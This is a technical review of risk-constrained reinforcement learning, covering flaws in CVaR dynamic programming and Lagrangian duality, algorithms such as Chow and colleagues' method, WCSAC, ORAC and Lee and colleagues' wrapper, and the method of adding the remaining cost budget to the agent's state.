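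If the agent plays safe, every episode in the worst half earns 0, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half averages −14, because it consists of the 20% of episodes that lose 50 and another 30% that earn 10. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, and randomising between the actions can't improve it. But the dynamic program returns 4. The values the formula assigns to each action for different divisions of the tail show why.

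| Share of the tail in the first state | Safe action | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The true CVaR of an action is the lowest value in its column, 0 for the safe action and −14 for the gamble. The program instead takes the higher value in each row and then the lowest of those, which is 4. This effectively lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the adversary has divided the tail. A real agent has to commit to a policy first, and no policy achieves 4 against every division. At the share of 0.6 the two actions tie, so the program may recommend the gamble.

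Tracking the tail fraction more finely doesn't fix the error, which comes from the order of the two choices. Hau and colleagues conclude that it undermines optimality claims in several papers and affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The original formula is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy. The corresponding formula for entropic value-at-risk is wrong even for that purpose, but Hau and colleagues provide a corrected one. Value-at-risk does allow a correct dynamic program, because its formula takes a maximum over the ways of dividing the tail, and two maximisations can be done in either order.

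The approach can also fail when a user changes the tail fraction after training. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a remaining level of 0.5, but need three different actions there. So no single policy that depends only on the state and the remaining level can be optimal for all three starting levels.

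### Whether a price can enforce a risk limit

The Lagrangian method also relies on swapping the order in which it chooses the policy and the multiplier λ. The difference between the optimal values under the two orders is called the duality gap.

In a CMDP, an agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start of an episode, and its expected return and expected cost are then weighted averages of theirs. The achievable pairs of expected return and cost therefore form a convex set, and some Lagrange multiplier gives the Lagrangian problem the same value as the constrained one. The argument normally also needs Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below the limit.

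CVaR doesn't average in this way. Suppose that an agent can do a job, which earns 10 and always costs 30, or do nothing. The limit is 25 on the CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes. If the agent does the job with probability p, its CVaR is 300p for p up to 0.1 and 30 after that. The limit therefore allows p = 1/12, for a return of 0.83. The Lagrangian agent maximises

10p − λ(CVaR − 25).

The agent's best choice is always to do the job when λ is below 1/3 and never to do it when λ is above 1/3. At λ = 1/3, both choices have a value of 8.33, and no other λ gives a lower best value. This is ten times the best return the limit allows, and exactly what a limit of 25 on the average cost would allow. No λ leads the agent to choose p = 1/12, because even at λ = 1/3 that choice is worth only 0.83.

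Fixing the extra variable ν in the formula for CVaR restores the averaging. At ν = 0, the constraint becomes 300p ≤ 25, which is linear in p, and a multiplier of 1/30 gives the correct value of 0.83. But a bad choice of ν makes the constraint too strict. At ν = 20, it becomes 20 + 100p ≤ 25, which allows only p = 0.05 and a return of 0.5. An algorithm therefore also has to search over ν, outside its other two searches.

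Lee and colleagues prove a result of this form, which they call parameterised strong duality, for the optimized certainty equivalents. For each fixed t, which plays the role of ν, there is no duality gap if Slater's condition holds. Choosing the best t then solves the original problem exactly, provided the condition also holds throughout some region around that t. If the policy is a neural network that can approximate any policy to within ε, the remaining gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where 1/(1 − γ) is 100 when γ = 0.99.

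Their theorem covers the risk of single steps, not the risk of an episode's total cost. For constraints on the CVaR of the total cost, they write that earlier work, including work by Chow and colleagues, had not shown any meaningful relation between the Lagrangian problem and the original one. The theorem also doesn't make the outer search easy, because the best return as a function of t may have more than one peak.

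### An existence proof without an algorithm

The duality argument does extend to totals if policies may use their full history. The average of g(C) over a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of their separate averages, even when g is highly nonlinear. Kadota, Kurano and Yasuda base their proof on this fact in *Regret-optimal policies in absorbing semi-Markov decision processes with multiple constraints*, a companion to their paper on discounted problems from the same year.

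The model has countably many states, finitely many actions and random times between decisions, and it runs until the system reaches a final state. The objective and the constraints are averages of chosen functions of the elapsed time and the total reward. The proof uses the set of joint distributions of these two totals that policies can produce. This set is convex and, in a technical sense, closed and bounded, and the Lagrangian is linear in the distribution. A standard minimax theorem then allows the order of optimization over policies and Lagrange multipliers to be swapped, and Slater's condition ensures that a suitable finite multiplier exists, so some history-dependent policy is optimal.

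Kadota and colleagues also describe such a policy. With the right Lagrange multipliers, it always picks an action that is best for the combined objective, given the current state and the running totals. Any constraint it meets with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

The theorem guarantees that the right Lagrange multipliers exist but gives no procedure for finding them. Each set of multipliers would require solving an equation for a function of the state and k + 2 continuous running totals, where k is the number of constraints. The equation also assumes known transition probabilities, which a reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have. According to Hau and colleagues, researchers regarded dynamic programming over accumulated reward as inefficient because it needs a continuous state space even when the original problem is finite. The tail fraction seemed more attractive because it always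 lies between 0 and 1.

Restricting the search to memoryless policies would simplify the equation but invalidate the proof. A memoryless policy can match a mixture's average return and cost, as the coin toss at the junction did for the policy with memory, but it can't always match the distribution of the totals. The set of achievable distributions may therefore not be convex.

For some constraints, adding a little memory is enough to make both the proof and the algorithm work. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) considers systems that must stay inside a safe region forever with probability at least 1 − ε. The best policy may depend on history and may need to randomise. A common shortcut divides the allowed risk among the steps, so a total risk of 0.1 over 1,000 steps becomes 0.0001 per step. This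 is safe but often much too strict, because a system that fails at one step would often fail at the next too, and the shortcut counts both failures.

Cordiano and colleagues instead add three variables to the state. One equals 1 for as long as the system has stayed safe, and another equals 1 only at the moment of the first violation. The expected sum of the second variable is therefore the probability of ever leaving the safe region, and the constraint becomes an ordinary limit on an expected sum. The third variable records γᵗ. Without it, the best policy would depend on time, because the objective is discounted and the constraint is not. They report that the resulting CMDP has no duality gap and that their algorithm converges to an optimal deterministic policy on the enlarged state. But the algorithm needs a model of the system, and the two safety variables treat all violations alike, so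 they don't suit a constraint that depends on how far the total exceeds a limit.

### Learning from rare episodes

Even with the right state and a sound Lagrangian problem, the agent still has to estimate the risk from data. The mean uses every episode, but the CVaR of the worst 10% depends mainly on the worst tenth of them. If costs vary about as much within the tail as overall, the agent needs roughly ten times as many episodes to estimate this CVaR as accurately as the mean, and about a hundred times as many for the worst 1%.

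Policy updates are also less reliable, because an episode whose cost is below ν has an excess of zero in the CVaR formula and gives no information about how to reduce the tail. A batch of 50 episodes contains about five with costs above ν at α = 0.1, and often none at α = 0.01.

Rare violations also make the Lagrange multiplier erratic, because most updates can move it in the wrong direction even when the average update is in the right one. Suppose a policy's cost is 1,025 in one episode in 1,000 and under 25 in the rest. Its expected excess over 25 is 1, twice an allowance of 0.5, so the multiplier should rise. If the algorithm updates the multiplier from batches of 100 episodes with a step size of 0.01, about 90% of the batches contain no violation and lower it by 0.005 (unless it is already zero). A batch with one violation has an average excess of 10 and raises it by 0.095.

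A distributional critic can extract more from each episode, because it learns from the cost of every step and not only from the final total. It has errors of its own, however. Marthe and colleagues bound the error in the estimated CVaR of a fixed policy when an algorithm stores each distribution as N equally likely values. With H steps and per-step rewards that span a range of Δ, the error is at most

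H²Δ/(2αN).

A test of the bound used a chain of 70 steps, with a reward of 0 or 1 at each step and N = 1,000. For α = 0.1, the error bound is 24.5, while the total reward lies between 0 and 70. The measured error grew with the square of the number of steps, as predicted, but was smaller than the bound by a constant factor. For a 1,000-step episode with the same settings, the bound would be 5,000, more than the largest possible total reward, and reducing it to 1 would take five million stored values. Practical errors may be far smaller, but the bound does not guarantee this. It also assumes that the transition probabilities are known, so estimating them from limited data would add further error.

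### Benchmarks that score the average

Researchers had little incentive to overcome these difficulties because the usual benchmarks measure safety by average cost. If the two-leg trip were a benchmark task with an average limit of 25, the policy that always goes fast and the policy that never exceeds the limit would both pass, but the fast policy would rank higher, with a return of 10 compared with 7.

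Stricter constraints have nevertheless improved results on these benchmarks, which Moghimi and Ávila Pires call somewhat surprising. On CarGoal1, the highest earlier return they found for a method that meets the average limit without learning a model of the environment is 22.09, from a version of TRPO that ends the episode as soon as the agent violates the constraint. An ideal algorithm for the average-cost problem would always achieve at least as high a return as a stricter method, since every policy that keeps all its episodes within the limit also meets the limit on average. The advantage must therefore come from training, where practical algorithms fall well short of the best policy that the average limit allows.

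## Algorithms for one fixed risk limit

Researchers had algorithms for several kinds of risk constraint well before 2026. Each algorithm trains an agent for one limit. The algorithms differ most in which costs they count. Some count the total cost of an episode, while others count the cost still to come or the cost of single steps.

### Trading return against the probability of failure

The easiest risk to constrain is the probability of a failure that ends the episode. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. They call such conditions error states and define a policy's risk ρ as the probability of ever reaching one. The agent must maximise its expected return V while keeping ρ at or below a limit ω.

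This is a chance constraint, but it fits into an ordinary CMDP. With a cost of 1 for reaching an error state and 0 for every other step, the expected undiscounted total cost is ρ, much as in Cordiano and colleagues' method. The agent doesn't need to track past cost, because it is always 0 until the episode ends.

The algorithm maximises the weighted sum

ξV − ρ, with ξ ≥ 0.

Dividing by ξ gives V − ρ/ξ, which is the objective of the Lagrangian method with multiplier λ = 1/ξ. The algorithm begins at ξ = 0, where only risk matters, so the agent first learns the safest policy it can. If even that policy has a risk above ω, the limit is probably impossible to meet. Otherwise, the algorithm raises ξ in small steps, continuing from its current estimates, until the risk exceeds ω. For each ξ, the agent uses a variant of Q-learning, which updates its estimate for an action from the observed outcome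 and its estimate for the next state. The agent keeps separate estimates of return and risk and picks the action with the best weighted sum.

For a fixed ξ and finitely many states, this learning converges to the best policy for the weighted sum, provided that return and risk have the same discount factor and, if there is no discounting, that episodes end. If only the return is discounted, the policy may oscillate. Discounting the risk as well prevents this but makes the risk estimate too low. The search over ξ has no such guarantee. It considers only deterministic policies, so it can leave some of the permitted risk unused when the best policy has to randomise.

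Geibel and Wysotzki tested the algorithm on a grid of 36 cells, 11 of them error states along two edges. Each move had a 0.21 probability of going in an unintended direction. The policy with the highest value had an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the risk limit of 0.13 in two cells. The safest policy had an average value of 0.442. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that kept the risk below the limit in every cell outside the error states.

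Their larger test used a tank that feeds a distillation column. Over 16 steps, the agent had to keep the outflow close to 0.8 while random inflows pushed the tank level towards its upper and lower bounds. Li and colleagues had solved this problem in 2002 with a method that assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows and fixes all the outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one controller that also fixed the outflows in advance and another that could observe the tank level. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow.

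| Controller | Failure probability up to 0.2 | Failure probability up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed plan | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed plan | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that observed the level did best, but the other two lacked that information. Of the two fixed plans, the learned one did better at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one. Learning has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about the dynamics or the inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki also applied it to a nonlinear version of the task that added limits on chemical concentrations. The lowest risk it reached there was 0.062.

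### Learning the policy, the tail and the price together

Most costs don't end the episode. Chow and colleagues constrain the CVaR of the total cost, which requires a search for the policy, the multiplier λ and the variable ν that marks where the tail begins. Their simplest algorithm runs a batch of episodes and then updates all three. For ν and λ, the updates are

ν ← ν + η₁λ(p/α − 1)

λ ← λ + η₂(ν + m/α − b),

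where p is the share of episodes that cost at least ν, m is the average of (C − ν)₊ over the batch, b is the limit, and η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. The policy update makes episodes with a high return more likely, after charging each episode λ(C − ν)₊/α.

Suppose that α = 0.05, b = 25 and ν = 20, and that 8 episodes in a batch of 100 have costs above 20, with excesses totaling 60. Since 8% is more than 5%, ν rises. The average excess m over the batch is 0.6, so the estimated CVaR is 20 + 0.6/0.05 = 32. That is 7 above the limit b, so λ rises too. The penalty is 200λ for an episode with a cost of 30 and zero for one with a cost of 19.

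The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that ν changes fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier λ slowest. When analyzing the policy updates, ν can therefore be treated as already settled at the VaR, and when analyzing the updates to λ, the policy can be treated as settled too. Chow and colleagues use this separation to prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length, and at least one policy that strictly satisfies the constraint.

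A local guarantee can be an advantage. In the earlier example of the job that earns 10 and costs 30, the best policy under a CVaR limit of 25 does the job with probability 1/12. At λ = 1/30 and ν = 0, no small change to the policy or to ν improves the objective, so this policy is a local solution. Always doing the job, with ν = 30, gives a higher objective value of 9.83 at the same λ. An algorithm that found the global optimum for each λ would never choose the right policy. A gradual search might reach it from a nearby starting point, but could also drift away because nearby probabilities give the same objective value.

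These updates are noisy when episodes are long, because the agent learns only from complete episodes. Chow and colleagues therefore also developed actor-critic versions, in which a second function, the critic, estimates the cost still to come so that the policy can improve after every step. These versions add a variable s to the state, which lets the policy respond to past cost. It starts at ν, falls as the agent incurs costs, and is below zero at the end if the total exceeded ν. With discounting, the algorithm also divides s by γ at each step. The risk penalty, λ(−s)₊/α, applies only at the end of the episode. The convergence proof for these versions assumes that the agent samples states in proportion to their discounted frequencies, which doesn't happen when it simply follows its policy.

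In one experiment, a buyer had up to 20 steps to purchase a good. Its price started at 1, and at each step it either doubled, with probability 0.65, or halved. Waiting cost 0.1 per step. The risk constraint either capped the CVaR of the worst 5% of outcomes at 3 or allowed the cost to exceed 3 in at most 5% of outcomes.

| Algorithm | Average cost | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.18 | 4.46 |
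| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic, chance limit | 1.82 | 4.01 |

All three constrained algorithms met their limits. A chance constraint does little to limit how bad the tail is, and in the last row the worst 5% of outcomes still averaged 4.01. Among the CVaR-constrained algorithms, actor-critic added much less to the average cost than policy gradient did. This difference must come from the training rather than from actor-critic's memory of past cost, because the buyer's only past cost is the cost of waiting, which follows from the number of steps.

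Both CVaR-constrained policies were also more cautious than necessary. Chow and colleagues blame local optima and suggest combining the cautious policy with the unconstrained one until the CVaR reaches 3. If the buyer picked between the two policy-gradient policies at random, choosing the unconstrained one 41% of the time, the weighted average of their CVaRs would be 3. But the CVaR of a random mixture can be higher than the weighted average, and never lower, so the buyer may have to choose the unconstrained policy less often to keep the CVaR from exceeding 3.

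Chow and colleagues also tested the method on a simulator of online advertising, built from a company's data, that describes each user with 31 features. The agent chose among four classes of advertisement over 15 visits and tried to maximise clicks. With the constraint, the average number of discounted clicks fell from 0.396 to 0.287 for policy gradient and from 0.581 to 0.253 for actor-critic. The average for the worst 5% reportedly rose from 0.037 to 0.126 for policy gradient and from 0 to 0.137 for actor-critic, which would meet the required minimum of 0.12. These worst-case figures are hard to reconcile with the overall averages. A user who clicks contributes at least 0.75 after discounting, so policy gradient's average of 0.287 means that at least 61% of users never click, and the worst 5% should average 0.

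### Critics that learn the whole distribution

An ordinary critic learns the expected future cost, which doesn't describe the tail. A distributional critic estimates many quantiles of that cost for each state and action. Its usual training method, quantile regression, penalises underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 0.95 quantile, outcomes above the current estimate get a weight of 0.95 and outcomes below it get 0.05. The estimate settles where the two sides balance, with about 5% of outcomes above it.

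For example, suppose an action has a cost of 240 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the current estimate is between 0 and 240. For the 0.95 quantile, the upward pull is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the downward pull is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the estimate rises to 240. For the 0.85 quantile, the upward pull is 0.085 and the downward pull is 0.135, so the estimate falls to 0. An ordinary critic would learn the average cost, 24.

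The agent can learn these quantiles before an episode ends. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual procedure, which compares the current estimates with the cost of one step plus the discounted estimates for the next state. It also replaces the absolute error with the Huber loss, which is smooth near zero and makes training more stable but the quantiles slightly inexact. Once the critic has its quantiles, the agent can calculate CVaR by averaging the highest ones, without searching for ν. With 20 evenly spaced quantiles and α = 0.1, it averages the top two.

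Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues developed in papers from 2021 and 2023, adds such a critic to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages varied actions. Write Q for the expected future return and Z for the random future cost after taking an action in a state. The agent improves its policy on

Q − λ(CVaR_α(Z) − b),

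averaged over the states it visits, and adjusts λ as in the ordinary Lagrangian method.

WCSAC therefore constrains future cost rather than the episode total, and it doesn't track past cost. It also doesn't strictly enforce the limit in every state, because it uses a single λ for all states. If half of the visited states had a CVaR of 0 and the other half had a CVaR of 2b, the average would be b and λ would not change.

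Distributional critics can also be used for other constraints. Moghimi and Ávila Pires mention that Jung and colleagues (2022) constrained a quantile of the cost distribution and Kim and colleagues (2024) a spectral risk measure. A quantile is the simplest to calculate, since the critic already estimates it, but it can change abruptly. If the probability of a cost of 240 rises from 9% to 11%, and the cost is otherwise 0, the 0.9 quantile jumps from 0 to 240, while the CVaR of the worst 10% only rises from 216 to 240. A multiplier based on the quantile would not respond to the rising probability until the jump.

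A spectral measure needs extra variables, as CVaR needs ν. Kim and colleagues adjust these variables in an outer loop and search for the best policy in an inner loop. Holding the variables fixed in the inner loop turns the risk constraint into a constraint on an ordinary expectation. They claim that the method converges to an optimum when the problem is small enough for its values to fit in a table. This is a stronger claim than Chow and colleagues' local convergence, but it doesn't extend to neural networks.

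### When caution prevents learning

An agent with a strict risk limit may never discover a safe route. If its critic overestimates the cost of an unfamiliar route, the agent avoids it and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a maze that has two routes to the goal. The short route costs 2 if a guard is absent and 20 if one is present. The long route always costs 4. The limit is 5 on the CVaR of the worst 5% of episodes. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short route costs 4.7 on average, which would meet a limit of 5 on the average cost, but its CVaR is 20. Only the long route meets the CVaR limit, but WCSAC often took neither route.

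The proposed remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), changes how the agent collects data. It trains several critics and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the agent knows little about an action. While exploring, the agent assumes the favourable end of the critics' estimates, with a higher return and lower cost quantiles than their average. It then shifts its action in the direction that looks best under these assumptions, staying within a set distance of its ordinary policy's action.

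ORAC also adjusts the price of cost during exploration to

max(0, λ − (b − optimistic CVaR)).

With λ = 3 and a limit of 10, an optimistic CVaR of 8 lowers λ to 1, and one of 12 raises it to 5. This is a rule of thumb because it subtracts an amount of cost from a penalty weight, so measuring cost in different units would change how strongly the agent reacts.

In the maze, each algorithm had ten training runs of 500,000 steps.

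| Guard present in | Algorithm | Runs that found the long route | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of episodes | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% of episodes | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% of episodes | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% of episodes | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

ORAC's higher success rates matter more than the averages in the last column, which count every failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the failures, WCSAC needed about 180,000 steps at the higher guard probability, compared with ORAC's 230,000, so ORAC was more reliable there but not faster. The maze also had a small bonus partway along the long route, because agents in early trials hadn't explored that route enough.

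The advantage is much smaller on two robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The baseline was plain SAC with a multiplier on average cost. The limit on the CVaR of the worst half of episodes was 10, and each episode lasted 400 steps.

| Algorithm | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: CVaR, worst half | PointButton1: return | PointButton1: CVaR, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, average limit | 35.1 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 29.4 |
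| WCSAC | 33.8 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| ORAC | 34.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |

Constraining the tail reduced it by about two thirds on PointGoal1 and lowered the return by less than 4%. But the baseline is weak, because its average costs of 15.5 and 19.7 exceeded even the average limit. Most differences between WCSAC and ORAC are well within the reported margins of error. When the limit applied to the worst quarter of episodes, both algorithms exceeded it on PointButton1, ORAC by more (12.7 compared with 11.4).

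A third test simulated a building that had to stay comfortable through random power cuts. The limit of 720 applied to the CVaR of the worst 5% of episodes, and both risk-averse agents met it, at about 700. ORAC had the better return, −1,299 compared with −1,418. During power cuts, the temperature was outside the comfort range in 65% of time steps with ORAC, 70% with WCSAC and 73% with the baseline. So even with the best agent, the building was uncomfortable most of the time during the rare events that the constraint was meant to address.

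WCSAC does not always converge to a policy that meets its limit. The experiments on the robot and building tasks therefore used a modified version that uses Kim and colleagues' simpler, linear treatment of CVaR. The modified version never found the long route in the maze, so the maze experiments used the original. ORAC builds on WCSAC and does not guarantee safety during training.

### A wrapper around standard algorithms

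Lee and colleagues took a more modular approach in 2025. Their method covers all the optimized certainty equivalents, including CVaR, and can use almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm without changing it. For CVaR, let v be the quantity to limit at a single step, such as a robot's speed, and let ν again mark the start of the tail. The method replaces the reward r at each step with

r + λ(b − ν − (v − ν)₊/α).

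If the limit is 1, α = 0.1, ν = 0.8 and λ = 2, a step at speed 0.7 earns a bonus of 0.4, and a step at speed 1 incurs a penalty of 3.6. A standard algorithm, PPO in the experiments, trains a policy on these rewards. The method then runs the policy, updates λ and ν from the results, and calls PPO again with the new rewards.

However, the theory requires a nearly optimal policy before every update of λ and ν, whereas Chow and colleagues' algorithm updates the policy, λ and ν together after each batch. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more computation than risk-neutral ones. They prove that it approaches a stationary point, where small changes to ν no longer help, but which may not be the best solution. Their bound on the number of updates grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted distance from such a point, so halving ε multiplies the bound by at least 64.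 Errors in PPO's solutions also limit how close the method can get to a stationary point.

In four navigation tasks, the trained agents had no cost at all in their last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Cost, plain PPO | Cost, risk-constrained | Return, plain PPO | Return, risk-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
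| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Ten episodes are too few to establish safety. An agent that incurred some cost in a quarter of its episodes would still have about a 6% chance of ten episodes in a row without any. The agent also gave up almost 90% of its return in the Button task.

These tasks also don't test sensitivity to risk, because the constrained quantity was 1 on unsafe steps and 0 on safe ones. For a quantity with only these two values, a CVaR limit over single steps is just a stricter limit on the average. The velocity tasks are more informative because speed varies continuously. In them, ν settled at the upper quantile of the agent's speeds, as the theory predicts, and the robots moved more cautiously than under plain PPO. Training took between 5 and 18 million steps, and Lee and colleagues had to tune the step sizes for λ and ν.

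### Was there really no practical solution?

The table lists what the earlier methods offered, for comparison with Moghimi and Ávila Pires's claim that the utility-constrained MDP had no practical solution.

| Method | Constraint | Costs it counts | Uses past cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki | Probability of failure | Whole episode | Not needed | Convergence for a fixed weight |
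| Chow and colleagues | CVaR or chance limit | Whole episode | In the actor-critic versions | Convergence to a local optimum |
| WCSAC and ORAC | CVaR | Cost to come | No | Experiments |
| Lee and colleagues | Optimized certainty equivalents | Single steps | Not needed | Convergence to near a stationary point |

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A CVaR or chance limit on the total cost is a special case of the utility-constrained problem, and Chow and colleagues had published algorithms, proofs and experiments for both kinds of limit a decade earlier. Their actor-critic versions also tracked past cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires credit them with this, and credit Xu and Mannor with showing in 2011 that adding accumulated reward to the state can solve chance-constrained problems.

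Chow and colleagues' actor-critic algorithm could also have been adapted to an expected-excess constraint with little new theory, though they don't discuss this case. The algorithm penalizes the part of the cost above ν. If we fix ν at the limit b and drop the division by α, the penalty becomes λ(C − b)₊, and λ only has to respond to the average excess. The resulting algorithm is simpler than the published one because it doesn't have to learn ν.

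The claim better describes what worked at scale. Chow and colleagues used critics that were linear in a fixed set of features, 4,096 of them in the advertising task, and set the number of simulated episodes at 500,000 for one experiment and a million for the other. Neither problem lasted more than 20 steps. WCSAC and ORAC could train neural networks on robot tasks with hundreds of steps, but without the limit on the episode total or the memory of past cost. Lee and colleagues covered many risk measures, though only over single steps. Kim and colleagues came closest to handling a broad class of constraints with a global guarantee, but the general problem also allows functions other than spectral measures, and the guarantee is for small problems.

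All these methods also fix the limit before training. In Chow and colleagues' algorithm, b appears only in the update for λ, but λ, ν and the policy have all adapted to it by the end of training, so a user who wants a different limit has to resume training. Geibel and Wysotzki's search could partly avoid this, because it starts from the safest policy and moves through a series of riskier ones. A designer could save them all and later pick the best one whose risk is below a new limit, but would have to store a separate policy for each level of risk.

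## Putting the remaining budget into the state

If the agent can observe how much of its budget remains, the limit becomes part of its starting state. A single policy can then respond to many limits, so the designer doesn't have to store a separate policy for each. Observing the remaining budget also lets the agent account for past cost, which it needs to do under a risk constraint on the episode's total cost.

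### One number added to the state

The extra number is the stock, which is the running total of cost minus the budget b. Without discounting, it follows

z₀ = −b, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + cₜ.

With a limit of 25, the stock starts at −25. A cost of 10 raises it to −15, and a further cost of 17 raises it to 2, which means the agent has overspent by 2. At the end of the episode, the stock equals C − b, the total cost minus the limit. An almost-sure limit therefore requires that the final stock never be positive, and the expected excess is the average of max(final stock, 0).

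The stock is all the agent needs to remember about past cost. Two histories that lead to the same state with the same stock leave the agent with the same possible futures and the same distance to the limit. At the junction of the two-leg trip, the stock is −25 after a free first leg and −5 after a costly one. An agent that maximises its average return doesn't need a running total of reward, because past reward adds the same amount to every option.

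With a discount factor γ, the stock also grows at each step:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ + cₜ)/γ.

This version solves the earlier two-action example, in which staying earns 1, stopping ends the episode, and the return may not exceed 1. In that example the reward is also the cost, so the stock starts at −1. Moghimi and Ávila Pires show that the best policy is to stay whenever the stock is at most −1 and to stop otherwise. The agent stays once, which brings the stock to (−1 + 1)/γ = 0, and then stops. Every episode earns exactly 1, whereas the coin toss earned nothing in 47% of episodes and exceeded the limit in 28%.

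The same rule works for other limits. With γ = 0.9, it gives these results:

| Limit | Stock before each choice | Number of stays | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2, −1.11, −0.12 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −3, −2.22, −1.36, −0.40 | 3 | 2.71 |

Adding the stock to the state does not rule out the coin toss under a limit on the average, because the plan and the coin toss both earn 1 on average. A constraint on expected excess distinguishes them, since the expected excess is 0 for the plan and 0.47 for the coin toss.

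The training program draws each episode's starting budget at random from a range, because a neural network can't learn the rule for every limit from episodes that all start with the same budget. After training, the user can enter any budget in that range. Without discounting, experience with one budget also helps with others. An agent that started with 60 and has used 20 faces the same problem as one that reaches the same state with a starting budget of 40 unused.

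The starting stock can also specify a target to hit exactly. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that must collect a given number of apples and receives a penalty equal to the difference between its final count and that number. With a starting stock of −3, the best policy collects three apples, and with −2 it collects two. They also trained a single agent to reach different chosen scores in the video game Pong.

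However, *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of risk-averse control, notes that methods that enlarge the state typically need more computation than methods that use only the original state.

### From probability targets to CVaR

In 1977, according to Ávila Pires and colleagues, Kreps outlined a statistic similar to the stock. In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Xu and Mannor used accumulated reward to maximise the probability of reaching a target. Their example is a driver with a plane to catch, who cares more about arriving before departure than about the average journey time.

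A two-step problem shows how including the accumulated reward in the state can help. The first step earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that earns 1 or −2 with equal probability. The goal is a total of at least 0. Always playing safe and always gambling each succeed half the time. Playing safe after a gain and gambling after a loss succeeds 75% of the time.

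Xu and Mannor prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is very unlikely. They prove this by converting the knapsack problem, packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, into a problem of this kind. But the difficulty depends on how many totals are possible. If each of T rewards is a whole number between −K and K, the total has only 2TK + 1 possible values, and a standard algorithm can solve the enlarged problem in time polynomial in T, K and the numbers of states and actions. For other rewards, they round to a grid with spacing ε/T, and the resulting policy reaches the target V at least as often as any other policy reaches V + ε. With T = 1,000, K = 1 and ε = 1, the rounded rewards have about two million possible totals.

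The same enlarged state handles a chance constraint. Xu and Mannor give the agent a second reward of 1 at the end if the total reaches the target. The average of this reward is the probability of reaching the target, so the problem becomes an ordinary CMDP, which linear programming can solve. The best policy may have to randomise, though it never needs to when the agent only maximises the probability of reaching the target.

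In their construction, the total starts at 0 and the target appears in the final reward, so a new target requires a new calculation. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) puts the target in the starting state instead. One pass of dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step, then finds the best probability for every starting state and target.

Bäuerle and Ott introduced the discounted stock, also in 2011, to maximise the CVaR of returns. For costs, their approach uses the formula for CVaR as the minimum over ν of ν + E[(C − ν)₊]/α. The expectation in this formula is the expected excess over a budget of ν. For a given ν, an agent that starts with a stock of −ν and minimises its expected excess therefore minimises the whole expression. Chow and colleagues' algorithm adjusts ν during training, whereas this approach uses it as a starting budget.

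The user still has to search over ν, but ν is a single number. If one policy is nearly optimal for every starting stock, the user can run it from each ν in a grid and keep the ν that gives the lowest result. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this can come as close as desired to the best CVaR. Raising ν by 1 raises the formula by at most 1, so a grid spacing of 1 adds at most 1 to the result. Errors in the policy matter more, because the formula divides them by α. At α = 0.01, an expected excess that is 0.1 too high can raise CVaR by 10.

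Ávila Pires and colleagues leave the range of the grid to be chosen case by case. The range is easy to choose when the cost has known bounds. If an episode can cost between 0 and 1,000, the best ν also lies within those bounds, because the best ν is the value-at-risk.

A limit on CVaR needs more than the right starting budget. For a given ν, the constraint CVaR ≤ b becomes

E[(C − ν)₊] ≤ α(b − ν),

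so each ν has its own allowance for expected excess. In the earlier example of the job that costs 30, where b = 25 and α = 0.1, the allowance is 2.5 for a starting budget of 0 but only 0.5 for one of 20. The algorithm must find the right multiplier λ for each ν and then compare the returns. A policy trained with the same allowance for every budget can't supply the answers without more training.

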